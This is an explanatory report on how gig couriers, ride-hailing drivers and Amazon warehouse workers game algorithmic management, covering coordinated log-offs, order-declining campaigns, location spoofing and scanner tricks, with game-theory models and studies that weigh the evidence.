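# How workers game algorithmic managers, and what this implies for AI that directs people

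## What algorithmic managers do and what counts as gaming them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work: assigning, timing, scoring, paying, disciplining or dismissing people. The software, called the algorithmic manager, may follow fixed rules, apply a predictor trained on past data, or run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the practice started in food delivery and ride-hailing and has since spread to cleaning, care work, translation and other services.

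Employers can rarely see good work directly, so the software that manages workers uses a number, such as parcels scanned per hour, as a measure of what the employer wants. Workers find out what the software counts, and some game it, which means they deliberately act on what it measures or infers to get a better result than its designers intended. The term is neutral, since some gaming is fraud and some breaks no rule.

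What can an AI system that directs people learn from how they game it? And what may it do about gaming without coercing them?

### How many people work under it

The highest adoption figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The survey covered 15 tools, with uses ranging from scheduling to tracking location and sanctioning poor performance, and counted a firm as an adopter if it used any one of them. In a later brief, the OECD attributes the high rates to this broad definition, which includes even collecting worker data that nobody processes. The definition does not fully explain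 the American rate, however, since more than three-quarters of managers there reported ten or more of the 15 tools.

Workers report less algorithmic management than firms do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), surveyed the working-age population of every member state. Software set the schedules of 24% of workers and allocated tasks to 21%, while 37% had their hours monitored automatically. The two surveys are compatible, because a firm that uses software to schedule one department counts as a full adopter in the OECD's figures but adds only that department's staff to the Commission's. The workers' figures are the better guide to gaming, because people can only game software that acts on them.

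Platform workers, who get their jobs through an app or website that matches them with customers, are a much smaller group. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, published in 2026, puts them at 2–5% of EU employment, based on several representative surveys. With roughly 200 million people employed in the EU, that is between 4 and 10 million. The Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU* gives much higher figures: 28.3 million for 2022 and a forecast of 43 million by 2025. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote on 1 December 2026 that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and linked to the Council of the EU. But the Council's *Spotlight* gives that number only as a forecast.

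### One delivery, from offer to sanction

DoorDash, an American delivery company, publishes the rules its software uses to manage couriers, so readers can follow a single job through the system.

A DoorDash job starts as an offer on the courier's phone, showing the pick-up and drop-off points, an estimated time and a guaranteed minimum payment. DoorDash treats its couriers as independent contractors, and its access policy gives them the right to decline any offer. But it tracks their acceptance rate, which is the share of the last 100 offers that the courier took. An offer that times out counts as declined. According to DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained*, there is no minimum acceptance rate, but couriers who accept more offers are more likely to reach a high rewards tier. Couriers in the Platinum tier get priority access to high-paying orders.

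DoorDash's *Your Door to Reliable Paydays* describes two pay modes. In the first, the software sets a base amount for each offer, from $2 to $10 or more, based on the estimated time, the distance and the "desirability" of the job. The second pays an hourly rate for active time, measured from when the courier accepts an order until it is complete. Couriers also receive tips in both modes. They may not learn the total until the end, because the offer screen shows only the guaranteed minimum. DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works* justifies this as a way to treat couriers fairly and keep their earnings consistent.

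While couriers are on the road, the software tracks their location and time. The on-time rate covers the last 100 completed offers and compares when the courier completed each one with the delivery time on the original offer screen. That time is an estimate based on the expected wait at the store, distance, traffic and speed limits. The app may show a revised deadline after pick-up, but the rate is still based on the original. The completion rate is the share of the last 100 accepted orders that the courier finished, and it must stay at 90% or above.

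The customer then gives a rating of one to five stars. The average of the last 100 ratings must stay at or above 4.2, although DoorDash excludes low ratings that follow a long restaurant wait or extreme weather. In some areas the company is also testing a quality rate, which drops by one point for an order with a missing or damaged item and by three for an order that did not reach the customer. DoorDash checks each complaint against delivery photos and the customer's history before counting it, but does not specify whether staff or software do the checking.

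A courier who falls below a threshold may lose access to certain work or be deactivated, meaning the platform suspends or closes their account. Deactivated couriers can appeal. A 2024 EU directive goes further and requires that a human make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws, and Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had done so by 1 December.

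Other platforms use similar controls but rely on them to different degrees. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*, an account of research by the accounting scholar Emma McDaid, lists five controls in Uber's driver app: star ratings, GPS monitoring of driving, rider allocation, shifting prices and chatbot support. Uber drivers needed an average of about 4.5 or 4.6 stars over their last 500 trips, so a few four-star ratings could pull a new driver with few other trips below the required average.

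### Why any measure can be gamed

DoorDash wants good deliveries, but none of the numbers on that list directly measures how good a delivery is. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, trace gaming to this gap. Anyone who hands out something scarce, such as jobs, credit or university places, can either treat everyone alike, as a lottery does, or try to tell people apart by some quality such as skill or risk. They call this quality the key characteristic and argue that nobody can observe it directly. Police have to infer even a driver's impairment from the alcohol in their breath, which is a close substitute but not the same thing. The decision-maker therefore applies rules to proxies, which are observable facts that were associated with the key characteristic in the past. Human supervisors also do this, though less rigidly, so gaming did not begin with software.

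A proxy works as long as the same behaviour produces both good results and good numbers. When pay or dismissal depends on the number, people have a reason to look for other ways to improve it. A courier who wants a better on-time rate could ride more efficiently or decline every offer from a restaurant with a slow kitchen. Both raise the rate, but declining offers makes no delivery faster and passes the slow restaurant's orders to other couriers. The software still uses the rate to measure punctuality, though the rate now partly reflects which orders the courier accepts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

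Interviews with 17 couriers and 23 customers in China, reported in *When Data Becomes Judgment* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), show the law applying to delivery maps. Customers there watch the courier as a moving dot, and the study found that they read a stationary dot as laziness. Complaints can cost a courier money. One courier described learning to look "normal", always moving forward, and said that when an order had stood still for long, the solution was to "move a bit" or message the customer first. Another kept to the app's default route despite knowing faster shortcuts, because the shortcuts ran through places without a signal, where the dot would vanish. This kept the customer reassured but made the meal later. Interviews with 17 couriers cannot establish how common this is, and the study collected no data outside China. Meng and colleagues think China's penalties for complaints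 may strengthen the habit, but the couriers' reasoning applies wherever customers can see a worker's movements and the worker is penalised when they look wrong.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even when they know a good deal about how the algorithm works. A person can game an imperfect measure only if there is an easier way to change the score than earning it. A borrower scored on ten years of repayments has few such ways, but a courier has many, because couriers generate most of the data about themselves, minute by minute, by accepting jobs, moving, waiting and tapping the screen.

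### Five kinds of gaming

Workers can choose tasks on which they will do well, without interfering with the measurements. DoorDash's completion rule allows this even after a courier has accepted an order. Each order is worth one point, so a 90% minimum lets a courier drop ten orders in any hundred, and the courier could choose whichever jobs turn out worst before pick-up.

Workers can change the order or timing of the actions that a system records. A courier told Meng and colleagues that they sometimes prioritized orders that "look more dangerous" on the customer's screen, even when those orders were farther away. Uber drivers in McDaid's research switched the app off and on at different times to confuse the software. The recorded events really happened, but the workers arranged them to suit the customer or software that would see them.

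Sending false signals goes a step further, since the record no longer matches what happened. *Resilience through resistance*, a 2026 review by Williams and Rani of the International Labour Organization, describes people on websites for small online tasks who use a virtual private network, which disguises a computer's location. They appear to be in a rich country and so get the better-paid tasks that the site reserves for workers there.

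Some gaming works only if workers coordinate. Drivers may go offline together to trigger surge pricing, the automatic rise in fares when ride requests outnumber available drivers. Workers for Urban Company, an Indian home-services platform, used WhatsApp groups to pool screenshots of their earnings in different zones. From these they worked out how the software set pay, which none of them could have done from their own records alone.

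Finally, workers use outside tools to reveal job terms that the app hides. An app called Para read the data that DoorDash sent to couriers' phones and showed them the tip before they accepted a job. According to the digital-rights group EFF, DoorDash then removed the tip from the data, and Para's preview stopped working. Uber drivers often simply phoned passengers to ask for details that the app withheld.

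In practice, these kinds of gaming can overlap. Williams and Rani report that up to 40% of drivers run bots or register on several devices to compare rides and pick the best, which is using an outside tool to choose tasks. That percentage may be unreliable, because their own table of sources lists its source as a game-theory model and names no country.

### Where gaming shades into protest, error and theft

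Open protest differs from gaming because protesters want managers to notice and change a rule, whereas workers who game a rule usually profit only while it stays in place. Williams and Rani similarly distinguish formal resistance, which is visible and organised to change policy, from informal resistance, which workers keep discreet to avoid retaliation. They count coordinated log-offs as formal, alongside strikes and demonstrations. Yet a mass log-off looks the same in the data whether drivers are demanding better pay or waiting for the surge fare, and some may be doing both. KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike* reports that one demand of a walkout was to see the tip before accepting an order, which Para had once let drivers do covertly.

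Gaming requires intent, which logs don't record, so an honest error can look like gaming. A courier complained to Meng and colleagues that when the GPS froze briefly, steady riding looked like an unauthorised stop. DoorDash's contract rules prohibit both marking an unfinished job complete and repeatedly failing to mark a finished job promptly. A courier who marks a job late may have forgotten or, if paid by the hour, may be trying to extend their paid time. Workers' own accounts suggest that mistakes about this are not rare. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names.

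Theft, by contrast, does not depend on what the software measures, as when a courier eats the customer's dinner. Hourly pay is again the hard case, because a courier who dawdles is acting on a measure and also collecting money for minutes the job did not need. DoorDash calls this abuse and lists it with staged accidents, false GPS locations and the automated copying of its data, which it accused Para of doing. The list does not work as a definition of gaming, because it groups insurance fraud with an app that accurately showed couriers their pay, and it does not cover the Chinese courier who takes the slower road to stay visible on the map.

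## How drivers and couriers game prices, orders and locations

### The log-offs at Reagan National Airport

In May 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, D.C., told the local television station WJLA how they raised their own fares. The station's report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, describes a parking lot where 120 to 150 drivers gathered, sometimes for hours, to wait for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all turned off their apps for a minute or two. The surge pricing software counts drivers as available only while their apps are on, so it detected a shortage and raised the fare. Once the fare was high enough, the drivers came back online and took the rides.

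The drivers timed their log-offs by the flight schedule. In *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, Youn (2019) quotes a driver who said they knew when the planes landed and switched off five minutes before. The surge then reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Passengers paid the surge, and anyone who opened the app during a log-off might find no car at any price.

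Lyft treated the log-offs as fraud and warned that they could lead to deactivation. Uber said they were neither widespread nor permitted, and that technical safeguards helped prevent them. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, did not deny the log-offs but said drivers were working within both companies' terms. The drivers blamed low pay and complained that Uber kept 35–40% of the fare.

Drivers elsewhere had the same idea. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes a 2015 post on a London drivers' forum that urged others to stay logged off until the surge came. A year later, a driver at Los Angeles airport proposed that people take turns standing at the entrance with a sign saying the same. After the Washington reports, drivers elsewhere in the United States said they did it too, according to Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares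 through Surge Club*. Forum posts show that drivers wanted to coordinate, but not how often they succeeded.

### When it pays to log off

When some drivers log off, the fare rises, and a driver who stays online gets the first customer at that higher fare. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a game between two drivers to explain why anyone logs off anyway.

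In their model the fare has two parts. The base covers the time and distance of the trip, and the surge fee depends on demand D, the average number of customers, and supply S, the number of drivers online. When D exceeds S,

fare = base + maximum surge × (D − S) / D

and otherwise the fare is just the base. Demand lies between one and two customers, so there is work for at least one driver but not always for both.

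If both drivers stay online, there is no shortage, and each has a probability of D/2 of finding a customer at the base fare. If one logs off, the fare rises by less than the maximum surge. The driver who stayed online is sure of a customer at that fare, and the other comes back for the remaining demand, D − 1. If both log off, supply is zero and the fare rises by the maximum surge. Both then return and accept customers before the software can lower the price, and they share the demand equally again.

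With a base of $10, a driver's average earnings are as follows.

| Demand and maximum surge | Both stay online | This driver alone logs off | Only the other logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1.5, $10 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $13.33 | $15.00 |
| D = 1.8, $10 | $9.00 | $11.56 | $14.44 | $18.00 |
| D = 1.2, $5 | $6.00 | $2.17 | $10.83 | $9.00 |

In the first row, if one driver logs off, the fare rises to $10 + $10 × 0.5/1.5, or $13.33. That driver has only half a customer left on average and so earns $6.67, less than the $7.50 from staying online. But if the other driver logs off, logging off too earns $15, compared with $13.33 for staying online. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, both drivers online or both offline, in which neither driver gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and which outcome the drivers reach depends on whether they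 trust each other.

A shared parking lot helps drivers see that others are logging off. In *Once Upon a Lack of Surge*, a campaign story from the drivers' group Drivers United, a driver in an airport lot turns his phone round so that the others can see he is logging off.

At a demand of 1.8 there is nearly enough work for both drivers, so each earns more by logging off whatever the other does, and they don't need to trust each other. In the last row they face a prisoner's dilemma, because staying online always earns a driver more. If the other logs off, staying earns $10.83 rather than $9, and if the other stays, staying too earns much more than logging off. Both therefore stay online and earn $6 each, although they would have earned $9 each by logging off together.

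These figures assume that customers accept any fare. When Schröder and colleagues let demand fall as the price rises, drivers who log off risk losing the customer, so logging off is profitable in fewer situations. They also simulated 160 drivers, each of whom would log off only if enough other idle drivers were willing to. In quiet hours, the simulation produced short, repeated price spikes like those at Reagan National.

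### Looking for log-offs in price data

If surge pricing itself creates the incentive, the same thing should happen in other cities. Outsiders cannot see how many drivers are online, so Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of it in the prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, with a new estimate every 2 to 30 seconds.

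The researchers started with Reagan National, where drivers had already admitted to the log-offs. They estimated demand from the number of seats on arriving planes. The fare to Washington's Union Station jumped repeatedly in the late evening, but the jumps did not follow the arrivals. The researchers then separated slow price changes, which come from traffic, from fast ones, which come from the surge fee, and searched for other routes with many large, fast changes. They found routes with a similar pattern in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

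Schröder and colleagues think artificial shortages are likely at these places, but they warn that similar prices do not show that drivers caused every surge. A late train or a concert could also cause a sudden spike. Confirming that drivers were responsible might require directly observing how many were online. The researchers observed each route for only three to seven days, and only the airports had even a rough independent measure of demand. The data support the claim that the Washington pattern is common, but they can't establish that drivers in Warsaw caused surges there.

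Uber responded to the Washington reports with the most obvious remedy, a cap on the surge at Reagan National, but the data show that the spikes continued, all now at the same height because they stopped at the cap. Schröder and colleagues doubt that caps work, and think that a cap can even make logging off more attractive to drivers if customers are sensitive to price.

A cap on surge pricing can make surges more profitable for drivers if higher fares drive away many customers. Suppose that every extra dollar on a $10 fare drives away 3% of the original customers. A $20 surge leaves 40% of them paying $30, so drivers take $12 per original customer, slightly more than the $10 they take without a surge. With the surge capped at $10, 70% of customers stay and pay $20, and drivers take $14. If customers hardly react to price, however, a cap does weaken the incentive to log off. In the first row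 of the table, a maximum surge of $5 instead of $10 would make it better to stay online when the other driver logs off ($11.67 against $11.25). The case against caps therefore depends on how many customers leave when prices rise, which Schröder and colleagues did not measure.

### Do drivers come out ahead, and does it still work?

In the two-driver game, a successful log-off always leaves drivers better off. Yu and colleagues reach a result less favourable for drivers with a model that follows one area, such as a city centre, over time. Drivers keep arriving, the price moves gradually, and waiting costs money. Everyone logs off when the price drops below a threshold and returns when it reaches a target. Yu and colleagues prove that this can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver gains by being the only one to act differently.

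But they also prove that if the market is dense enough, drivers as a group earn less than they would at the steady price the platform aims for. When the drivers all log back on at once, the price falls until they next log off. Some drivers get a fare above the steady price, but many others get one below it, and waiting costs the group more. Riders may pay less on average, though they can't get a car while the price is climbing.

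The two models disagree because Schröder and colleagues assume that both drivers lock in the top fare, and their model leaves out the cheaper rides and the waiting that follow. One driver at Reagan National told Youn's colleagues in Washington that "everyone will get the surge", which would fit this simpler model. The driver may be right, but a driver is likely to remember a $19 surge better than the half-hour spent waiting for it. Without records of a whole night's earnings, it is hard to know whether the drivers in that lot were earning more overall by gaming the software or mostly taking turns at being paid well.

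It is also uncertain whether the trick still works, because it depends on the driver's pay rising with the passenger's fare, and Uber has since loosened that link in some places. In early 2023 it introduced a system in London that, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), lets the fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Uber previously took a fixed share, most recently 25%. Now both amounts depend on the place, the time, the chance that someone cancels and other factors that Uber does not disclose. A log-off could therefore raise the fare and leave the extra money with Uber.

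Drivers would also find it harder to tell whether a log-off had worked. Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers and found that pay became less predictable after the change and that Uber's share reached 50% on some trips. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid. A high price on one passenger's phone does not prove there is a shortage either, since Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft charge people very different amounts for identical trips.

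So the 2019 version probably works less well in London than it did in Washington. But Binns and colleagues did not look for log-offs, and a shortage of drivers may still raise pay under whatever formula Uber now uses. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) lists several models of the practice and their proposed remedies, including bonuses, price floors and a freeze period, but the field evidence it cites for the practice dates from 2020. In September 2026, the campaign group Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam over the new system on behalf of drivers in seven European countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*).

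### Declining cheap orders together

Couriers usually can't create a surge, but they can refuse work. In 2019 two DoorDash drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a courier declined an order, DoorDash seemed to offer it to someone else for perhaps 25 cents more, so they asked couriers to decline any order that paid less than $7. Their online forum had 40,000 members by April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2021).

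A courier who declines an order raises the pay only for whoever sees it next. Suppose that an order starts at $3 and gains 25 cents each time someone declines it. Members of the campaign hold out for $7, which takes 16 refusals, and everyone else accepts any offer. Suppose also that each offer goes to a member with a fixed probability q, equal to the members' share of couriers. The probability of at least one refusal is then q, of at least two q², and so on, and the average rise in pay is

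$0.25 × (q + q² + … + q¹⁶)

If half of the couriers take part, the average order pays about $0.25 more, or $3.25. If 90% take part, it pays about $1.83 more, or $4.83. Additional participation therefore raises pay far more when most couriers already take part, because an order's price climbs very far only if the order reaches many participants in a row.

Most of this money goes to free-riders, couriers who did not join but gain from the members' collective action without sharing its cost. A member gets an order only if the first 17 offers all go to members. If 90% of couriers join, this happens with about 17% of orders. The remaining 10% of couriers take the other 83%, at an average of about $4.40 per order. In a group of 100 couriers with 100 orders to share, members would earn about $1.30 each, less than half of the $3 they would have made if nobody had declined.

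The example exaggerates the problem because non-members in it are always free to take the next order. A courier who accepts an order is busy for about half an hour, so the couriers still waiting are more likely to be members. Researchers who modelled #DeclineNow included this effect and found that the outcome depends on whether couriers are scarce.

In their model, one order arrives every minute and a delivery takes 30 minutes, so 30 couriers are just enough. With 30 or fewer, no more than one courier is ever free at a time. If that courier is a member, they decline the order until its price, which rises by 25 cents after each refusal, reaches $7. A non-member takes the same order at the starting price. Nobody else is free to profit from a member's refusals, so there is no free-riding, and joining always raises a courier's earnings. At the $4 starting price used in the researchers' simulations,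 a member earns $3 more per order than a non-member, or $6 more per hour at two orders an hour.

With more than 30 couriers, several are free at once, so when one refuses an order, another gets it at higher pay. The average courier still gains from a campaign of any size, but members earn more than non-members only if the campaign is large and there are few surplus couriers. This is a problem for organisers because gig platforms usually have far more workers than jobs. In one large Asian city, for example, researchers counted 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs.

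One way round this is to work in shifts. Suppose there are 50 couriers, 40 of them members, and only 30 are needed. If the members split into two shifts, 20 of them work at a time alongside the 10 non-members, so there are no longer too many couriers and free-riding disappears. However, fewer members are then on hand to decline each order, and with 100 couriers the same two shifts would still leave twice as many as needed. Shifts are also harder to organise than declining orders, which a courier can do alone, because everyone has to agree on when to work and then keep to it.

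Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, simulated people who tried to influence résumé-sorting software by planting an agreed signal in their résumés. When some of them got the signal wrong, the success rate could fall from nearly 100% to under 60%. A small, careful group sometimes did better than one twice its size. The numbers don't carry over to couriers, because résumé software learns from data while DoorDash appears to follow a fixed pay rule, but small, careful groups of couriers might have a similar advantage.

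There is little direct evidence that #DeclineNow raised pay. Members told Bloomberg Businessweek that it had, but the magazine found no reliable way to measure the effect. In a test that drivers organised themselves, those who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour, while those who declined the worst ones grossed $21.15. This shows that drivers can earn more by being selective, but not that the campaign raised prices, because simply picking the best orders would also have increased their earnings. James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, provides a better illustration of prices rising, though it is only a single case. In 2023 he refused one delivery for the British company Deliveroo for 90 minutes and watched the offer rise from £6.04 to £9.20.

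The model also leaves out how refusals affect a courier's acceptance rate, and therefore their priority for high-paying orders. Meanwhile, the customer waits and the meal goes cold while the price rises.

#DeclineNow and the Uber log-offs are among 30 cases of collective action against algorithms that the same researchers compiled from forums, news reports and academic papers. About a third of the cases don't involve work. In one, a band asked fans to stream silent tracks for the royalties. In the work cases, freelancers on Upwork asked clients for particular ratings, and drivers in China arranged with restaurants to place artificial orders so that they could meet bonus targets. Nine cases involved pooling information, as when Uber drivers told one another whether a surge shown on the map really paid. These cases can't show how common any tactic is, because the researchers could only include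 those that somebody had written about.

### Choosing orders with better information

Couriers can also try to get better orders without a campaign. Some use outside apps to find out what a job will pay, as DoorDash couriers did with Para. *Disrupting Platform Capitalism*, a 2026 conference paper based on three years of fieldwork and interviews in the American gig economy, gives an app called Solo as another example. The paper also describes workers who keep several platforms' apps open and take the best offer.

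A courier who uses the app to see the tip can avoid an order that would barely cover the fuel, without giving the system any false data. The low-paying orders go instead to couriers without the app, or sit in the restaurant until someone takes them. Customers who tipped least, or who meant to tip in cash, wait longest.

The paper also found that, among the more technically minded workers, apps like these led to online communities of gig workers, and from there to new movements and worker cooperatives. Workers who had used the apps privately to find better tips now had a way into organised protest.

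Some couriers in Beijing go offline to avoid unwanted orders, a different purpose from that of the drivers in Washington. Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 couriers there for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers*. One explained that if the software assigned him an order to a bad location at a busy time, he could go offline, deliver it, hurry back and wait for a better one. If he stayed online, the software might add more orders in the same area. Another went offline when he had too many orders to deliver on time.

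The software receives the same signal from both couriers. The first gains better orders at the expense of whoever gets the ones he avoided. The second is harder to accuse of gaming because, in protecting his on-time record, he also spares customers late food, which is presumably the company's reason for keeping the record.

### False and borrowed locations

Platforms tend to offer work to whoever is nearest, so workers have a reason to appear nearby. One of the Beijing couriers did so honestly, by habitually waiting in an area full of restaurants. Others have found ways to appear nearby when they are not.

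In 2020, Spencer Soper of Bloomberg reported that drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars, were hanging smartphones in trees near Amazon depots and Whole Foods shops. They linked these phones to the ones they carried, which gave them an advantage in getting offers that went to the closest driver. The location data for the phones in the trees were accurate, but the software used them as the locations of the drivers, who were elsewhere.

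Drivers in Indonesia have sent false locations, a practice known as spoofing. Rida Qadri, who studied ride-hailing drivers in Jakarta, has described a market in unofficial apps called *tuyul*, after a spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals for its master. Some of these apps change the GPS position a phone reports, so a driver could appear to be at a crowded pick-up point while parked somewhere more comfortable.

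Unlike a log-off, neither trick creates any extra work. The drivers' extra money at Reagan National came from passengers, but here it comes mainly from other drivers who really are waiting outside the depot or station and lose the offer. If the driver who gets the offer is far away, the customer also waits longer. When enough people do this, honest drivers must either copy them or lose work.

Drivers sometimes fake their location to get a trip they are well placed to serve, rather than to take someone else's job. A pick-up point may have nowhere legal to park, or the map may put its entrance in the wrong place. A driver round the corner could then be ready to serve the passenger but lose the trip because the software calculates that another driver is closer. Spoofing corrects that error for the driver, but it also deprives the platform of the location data it would need to correct the error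 for everyone.

### Tapping "arrived" too early

Delivery apps record time partly through the courier's own taps: arrived at the restaurant, picked up, arrived at the customer, delivered. Suvarnapathaki, Shah and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 couriers in Hyderabad, India, for *'The Boring and The Tedious'* and report that marking oneself as "reached" before getting there is a common tactic.

Couriers report arriving before they do mainly to avoid penalties for delays they did not cause. A kitchen may be slow, a map wrong or an address hard to find, and the app's record of the delivery can leave all of this out. The couriers estimated that they spent 25–30% of their time on the platform waiting, generally without pay. Reporting an arrival early does the company little harm if the food arrives when it would have anyway. But the customer may go down to the street while the courier is still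 some way off, and a restaurant may look slower than it was because the record shows the courier waiting there before they arrived.

In Chen and colleagues' data on 100,000 couriers in Beijing, those with the lowest on-time rates averaged fewer than five orders a day, while those with the highest averaged more than 35. Couriers believe the software rewards punctuality with more work. The data fit that belief, but also a simpler explanation, that couriers who deliver all day get faster.

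In the Beijing interviews, couriers described tapping "delivery completion" too soon only by accident, not to improve their figures, and said that heavy fines could follow. The platform also gives couriers an honest way to get more time for some delays. If a restaurant is slow, the courier can report it up to twice, and each report adds six minutes to that order's deadline. A courier carrying several orders gets no extra time for the others, even though the wait delays those too. None of the 15 couriers mentioned an extension for a locked gate or a queue for the lift. One said he sometimes climbed more than 20 floors on foot so that his other orders would not be late.

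## How warehouse and desk workers game productivity scores

### How scans become a score

A courier's record depends partly on when the courier taps "arrived", while an Amazon warehouse worker's record comes from scans that the job requires anyway. Workers begin a shift by scanning their badge to log in to a workstation or handheld scanner, then scan almost everything they touch. Stowers, who put new stock away, scan each item and the shelf it goes on. Pickers, who fetch stock for orders, scan a container, the item's location and the item. Amazon needs these scans to track its stock, but each one also records who made it and when, so managers can see how fast everyone is working.

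Amazon uses the scans to calculate each worker's rate (units handled per hour) and takt time (average seconds between scans). Workers told the US Senate HELP Committee, which reported on Amazon's warehouses in December 2024, that managers expected them to stow as many as 350 items an hour, pick as many as 450 or seal as many as 600 small packages. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over a whole shift, and toilet visits, conversations and machine faults counted towards that average.

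Time off task is Amazon's name for minutes in which a worker's scanner records no activity. *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, an undated internal document for Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York, set out how managers there were to use it. Every gap of at least five minutes counted. Managers looked up the worker with the most time off task, whom the guidance calls the "top offender", and asked for an explanation. They could deduct time lost to "true barriers", such as a tracking fault, and move on to the worker with the next-highest total. Otherwise, 30 to 59 minutes led to a first written warning, 60 to 119 minutes in one day to a final warning, and two hours to dismissal. Someone already on a final warning could be dismissed for 30 minutes.

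Amazon has since relaxed the rule. In 2021 Dave Clark, who ran its consumer business, told staff that the company would average time off task over a longer period. He said the metric was mainly meant to find problems with the tools people used, and only secondarily to identify underperformers. By 2024 Amazon's lawyers were telling the Senate committee that time off task began only after more than an hour of "unknown idle time" in a shift. But managers can still see idle time as it builds up, and workers told the committee that managers come and ask where they have been.

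### Who described the tricks

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) gives the best account of how workers game these measures. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of their members, who worked at 16 warehouses in 12 US states. The interviewees called their methods "tricks".

The study explains how the tricks work but can't establish how common they are. Cheon found the 16 interviewees, 13 of them in their twenties, in forums where workers swap advice, so they probably knew more tricks than most of their colleagues. Several tricks were each reported by only one interviewee, who was sometimes describing what other people did. Cheon had no access to the warehouses, so she could not watch anyone use a trick or check the claimed gains against Amazon's records. The interviews could also understate how common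 the tricks are, because many workers refused to talk, often citing confidentiality agreements, and the researchers suspect that those who did talk kept some tricks to themselves.

### Scanning without the walking

One stower explained how he put away ten copies of the same book. The normal procedure for each copy is to scan it, put it on the shelf and scan the shelf. Instead, he scanned one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved all ten books in one pile. The software counts each pair of scans as one item shelved, so it records ten very fast stows.

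His takt time improves partly because he really does work faster, reaching for the shelf once rather than ten times. The stock record is correct as long as he counts properly. If he scans ten times but has only nine books, Amazon will try to sell a copy it can't find.

"Virtual picking" is riskier. A picker with a printer on her cart reprinted the barcodes for items and their locations, then scanned them all from one spot. This exploits the assumption that anyone who scans a shelf's barcode is standing at that shelf. She said it greatly raised her rate, and that without such tricks pickers keep making the same trips back and forth on the computer's instructions.

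Her account doesn't make clear whether she collected the items before or after scanning. If she had already collected them in one trip, virtual picking saved her unnecessary walking. If she fetched them later, the records would show stock in a container while it was still on a shelf. Either way, virtual picking removes a safeguard, because scanning the actual shelf and item helps catch picking errors. Another interviewee described mismatches between Amazon's stock and its online store as the company's "biggest issue".

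### Leaving the slow work to someone else

The software also assigns pickers their routes, and some are much slower because the items are far apart. A picker with a slow route could log out and wait five minutes. The software treats anyone who logs out as having stopped work, so it gives the route to someone else to get the orders out on time. The picker then logs back in and will probably get a better route. The new route only has to be about 9% faster to make up for the lost five minutes within an hour.

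Unlike the stower with the books, this picker saves the warehouse no work, because another worker still has to walk the long route, and that worker's rate suffers instead. The picker is like a courier who declines orders from a slow restaurant, except that the picker has no official right to decline.

Rates also count every item as one unit, whether it is a chocolate bar or a popcorn machine. Pickers who can choose the order of their work take a large batch of chocolate bars first, which raises their rate and gives them time for the heavy items later. Picking the popcorn machines later in the shift harms nobody and leaves the rate for the whole day unchanged, since the same items take the same hours, but it keeps the rate on screen high while a manager might be looking. If a worker never gets to the popcorn machines, a colleague has to pick them and ends up with a lower rate and a sore back.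 One interviewee thought Amazon should reward people for handling large items, which would remove the reason for the trick.

### A scan from the next station

A stower who needed the toilet would avoid accumulating time off task by asking a friend at a nearby station to come over after two or three minutes and stow one item with the stower's scanner. The software attributes each scan to whoever is logged in to the scanner. The friend loses about 30 seconds. The scan is recorded under the wrong name, but the stock record stays accurate because the friend does shelve the item.

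The trick works because time off task depends on the length of each gap. If the limit is three minutes, one scan halfway through covers an absence of almost six minutes. The trick does little for takt time, since a worker with nine hours of scanning can make up for a five-minute absence by working about 1% faster for the rest of the shift. Under the definition Amazon gave the Senate committee, one toilet visit would no longer count as time off task, though several could contribute to an hour of idle time. Cheon collected most of the forum posts between late 2020 and late 2021, so the trick may be less useful now.

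Pickers could themselves stop the clock that measured time since their last scan by opening a menu on the workstation screen, and some did this before going to the toilet. Others stretched their official breaks, which were timed from the last scan before the break to the first one after it. They prepared two items for scanning, scanned one as the break began and scanned the other when they came back, so they didn't have to use break time to prepare the next item.

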